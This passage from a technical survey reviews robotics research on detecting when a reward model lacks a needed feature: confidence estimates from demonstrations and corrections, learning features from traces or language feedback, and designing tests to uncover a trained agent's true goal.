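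For goal inference, $D$ could instead be the agent's choices, and $M_\Psi$ a goal hypothesis with a rule for how an agent with that goal would act. "Is green" would then score well, because it predicts which blocks the robot picks up. With hundreds of proposals, some will fit by chance, so the observer should test the selected predicates on choices not used to select them. If none predicts the new choices, the right predicate may be missing from the proposals, and a person may have to supply it.

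## Detecting a missing feature and asking a person for it

Someone has to notice that a predicate is missing before a person can supply it. Robotics researchers have studied this problem in robots that learn what people want from demonstrations and corrections. These robots check for behavior that no listed hypothesis explains well, and some then ask a person for help.

### Features instead of predicates

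These robots usually use *reward features*, the numerical counterpart of predicates. A feature has a value, such as the distance from the robot's hand to a laptop, and a threshold on that value gives a predicate such as "near the laptop".

A goal hypothesis is then a set of weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, write the cost of a trajectory $x$ as

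$$C_\theta(x) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(x)$$

where $\Phi_i(x)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the trajectory and $\theta_i$ is its weight. If no feature measures the distance to the person, no choice of weights can express "keep the coffee away from me".

### Low confidence under every hypothesis

People don't always choose the best trajectory, so the model makes a trajectory exponentially more probable the less it costs:

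$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

When the confidence parameter $\beta$ is 0, all trajectories are equally probable. As $\beta$ grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the lowest-cost trajectory. Many methods fix $\beta$ in advance and must then attribute any behavior to some set of weights. Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ and the weights together. They keep the weight vector at length 1, because multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten would otherwise leave every prediction unchanged.

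Suppose a person carries a cup ten times. Each time, the route can be low or high, and far from the laptop or near it. A high route costs 1 on the height feature, and a near one costs 1 on the laptop feature. One person wants the cup low, and takes a low route nine times and a far one five times. Another wants to keep the cup away from their own body, which is not a listed feature, and takes low routes five times and far ones five times. The values of $\beta$ that fit best are:

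| Weights | Person who wants the cup low | Person who protects their clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Height only | 2.2 | 0 |
| Laptop only | 0 | 0 |
| Both equally | 1.2 | 0 |

The 2.2 is the natural logarithm of nine-to-one odds ($\ln 9 \approx 2.2$). For the second person, no hypothesis does better than random choice. If the observer adds distance from the person's body as a feature, and nine of the ten routes kept away from the body, the best $\beta$ for that feature alone rises from 0 to 2.2. The behavior had seemed random because the original list lacked the feature it depended on.

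### Twelve people with a coffee cup

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The listed features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

| Instruction | Feature listed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | yes | high confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
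| Keep the cup away from your body | no | low confidence in all weights |
| The same, from another starting position | no | high confidence in "avoid the laptop" for some demonstrations, low confidence for others |
| Stay close to the table | yes | unclear from one demonstration, right weights from all 12 together |

From the new starting position, some routes around the person also happened to avoid the laptop. The method then explained the behavior with the wrong feature and gave little sign that anything was missing.

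The table task produced the opposite error. The optimal path under the formula drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy even though the list contained the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

### Pushes that should not count

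The same group adapted the method to corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves. The estimate has to be fast, so they compare the push $u$ with the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which wastes little effort and gives a high estimate. Someone who twists the arm to level the cup may also lower it slightly, but a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far. The estimate is then low, so the robot mostly ignores the push instead of concluding that the person cares about height.

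In a user study, another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the feature they were correcting was not on the robot's list, and robots that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the intended behavior than robots that learned from every push. When the feature was on the list, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$, but no difference in how well it completed the task or understood what they wanted.

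This is good evidence that detecting misfit can prevent false conclusions. But the researchers calibrated the method on earlier pushes for which they knew whether the feature was listed. The robot also had no way to learn the missing feature.

### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) added that step in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature is absent.

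A trace contains much more information about the feature than a demonstration of the whole task, because the feature should fall at every step. Any two states in a trace therefore form a training example, with the earlier state ranked higher. A trace of 39 states, the average in the main experiments, gives $39 \times 38 / 2 = 741$ ranked pairs, so ten traces give 7,410. Another 90 pairs teach the network that all the traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. A small neural network learns a feature $\phi$ from these pairs with the rule

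$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

The robot adds $\phi$ to its list, goes back to the push it could not explain, and uses it to set the new weight.

With ten traces, the network closely reproduced most of the six features that an expert taught. It learned only the rough shape of the hardest one, which penalized passing between two objects. The rewards learned from traces were also closer to the true ones than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from whole demonstrations. This held at every amount of data tested, even though the demonstrations averaged 61 states and were longer than the traces.

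Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built from them still beat deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real robot. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify and teach a feature that only they have in mind. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that anyone would know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

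The network learned poorly when its raw data included both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The main results come from giving it only one or the other.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to learning from demonstrations. In this extension, the person teaches each feature separately, without a misfit prompting it, and then demonstrates how to combine them.

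### Teaching a predicate in words

Some distinctions are easier to explain in words than to show with a trace. *InterPreT* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to turn a person's comments on a robot's actions in a kitchen into predicates written as Python functions. If the robot tries to pick up a coaster, the person might type that the coaster is too large to grasp. GPT-4 then proposes the predicate `obj_graspable(a)`, writes code for it, and records that it is false for the coaster.

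GPT-4 also uses the person's later comments to correct the code. One version of "on" required the upper object to lie entirely within the width of the lower one. When the person's feedback implied that the red block was on the blue block but the function returned false, GPT-4 changed the test to require only an overlap.

The robot started with no learned predicates and practiced on ten simple tasks in each of three simulated settings. Each training run needed between 17 and 55 comments. A planning program then used the learned predicates for harder tasks with new objects and new combinations of goals. It succeeded in 73% of them, compared with 38% for a language model that wrote its own checks and plans without feedback. A real robot succeeded in 40% of the hardest tests. The researchers attribute a severe drop in performance in one of the two real settings to failed movements, which became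 more common as the tasks grew longer.

The wording of the comments made little difference. With varied phrasing, one run produced `gripper_empty()` and another `hand_empty()`, but every run succeeded on all the test tasks.

InterPreT needs no measure of misfit, because the person sees the failure and says what caused it. Its predicates are easier to combine into formulas than numerical features. But the code that defines them can use only what the perception software outputs, such as each object's category, position and size. The person must also know the rule that the robot broke.

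### Neglected features and missing ones

Two systems from 2026 are better at asking questions, but only about features already on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) estimates a separate confidence for each feature. If someone always keeps a cup upright but moves past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot can't tell which from these demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks for more.

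In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance worsened it by 0.018. Much of the benefit came from knowing which feature to emphasize when learning from the new demonstrations. When the researchers gave the other groups' data the same emphasis, the differences between groups were no longer significant.

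In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. When there were few questions, focusing on neglected features improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method.

An observer could put the same kind of question to a trained agent by offering it two objects or routes. However, this way of choosing questions cannot find a missing feature, because it favors pairs whose answers would reveal the most about the weights of the listed features. If two options differ only in an unlisted feature, every hypothesis predicts an even choice, so the answer would reveal nothing about those weights and the method has no basis for selecting the pair.

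Those are the pairs an observer should test when looking for gaps. In the charger example from "What a fixed set of propositions cannot express", checking for low confidence would not have revealed the gap, because "Reach the top-left quadrant" fits all ten visits perfectly and $\beta$ would be as high as possible. The observer could instead offer the agent a choice between two equally distant cells in that quadrant, only one of which has the charger. If the agent had no preference, the chance of it choosing the same cell in all ten trials would be only 1 in 512. The observer should also swap the cells' positions, in case the agent tends to turn left.

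### An agent nobody can ask

A trained agent's behavior may fit every listed goal badly for reasons other than a missing feature. Its policy may be random, or it may lack the skill to reach its goal.

An observer with a copy of the network can check for randomness by reading the network's action probabilities. If they are close to even in every layout, the agent is choosing at random. If the agent almost always goes left in some layouts and right in others, something in its input determines the choice, though the agent may only be responding to something meaningless, such as the background. To check for lack of skill, the observer can use easier layouts, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did when they timed their agents in small mazes. A misfit that disappears when the route is short probably comes from difficulty with navigation.

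Deciding how low $\beta$ must be is harder. The observer could train other agents on known rewards, remove a relevant feature from the list, and see how far $\beta$ falls. But an agent trained on a known reward may have learned a different goal, so these calibration examples could be wrong.

The largest obstacle is that perhaps nobody knows what the missing feature is. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* assumes that the person who pushed the robot knows what they wanted to change. In goal inference, the agent can't provide a feature trace, and the observer doesn't know which one to make.

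*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the missing feature. The model compares a demonstration with the best trajectory under the current reward, names a feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. The system then relearns the reward weights and repeats the process if the trajectories still differ too much. In simulation, however, it measured that difference with the true features, which an observer of an unknown goal doesn't have. The language model is also likely to propose features with ordinary names (see "Predicates proposed by language and vision-language models").

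### Separating features that move together

If a missing feature has always varied together with a listed one, there is no misfit to detect, because the listed feature explains the behavior equally well, as the laptop did for some of the people who were protecting their clothes. Repeating the same tests would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

New situations can help a robot learn which of two nearby objects a feature depends on. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) extends feature traces by letting a person move objects while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the traces moved only the robot, every model tested learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the traces moved the laptop away instead, a model that received each object's type and position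 relative to the robot's hand learned approximately the right feature. Two models that were more flexible marked too large an area as costly, and the original trace-learning network could not link the feature to the laptop.

The researchers made all the traces themselves and already knew that the laptop mattered, so although the experiment shows that rearranging a scene can resolve an ambiguity, it doesn't show that an observer would know what to rearrange.

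New tests also need to be analyzed separately from old ones. Suppose an agent avoids the laptop in nine of ten old tests, which gives $\beta \approx 2.2$ for "avoid the laptop". In ten new tests, avoiding the laptop no longer means avoiding the person, and the agent avoids the laptop only five times. The new tests alone give $\beta = 0$, but all 20 together give $\ln(14/6) \approx 0.85$, which could be misread as evidence that the agent has the original goal but is slightly careless.

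An observer who hasn't guessed the missing feature can still run such tests by varying colors, positions, backgrounds and lighting at random. Bobu and colleagues also expect more varied data to be harder for a single wrong hypothesis to explain. The green-line test in "Maze agents that follow a colour channel" exposed a misfit this way, although the researchers chose the color deliberately. Random variation would show that "seek yellow" was wrong, and recording which changes altered the agent's choice would suggest that color mattered. Someone would still have to think of separating the color into channels.
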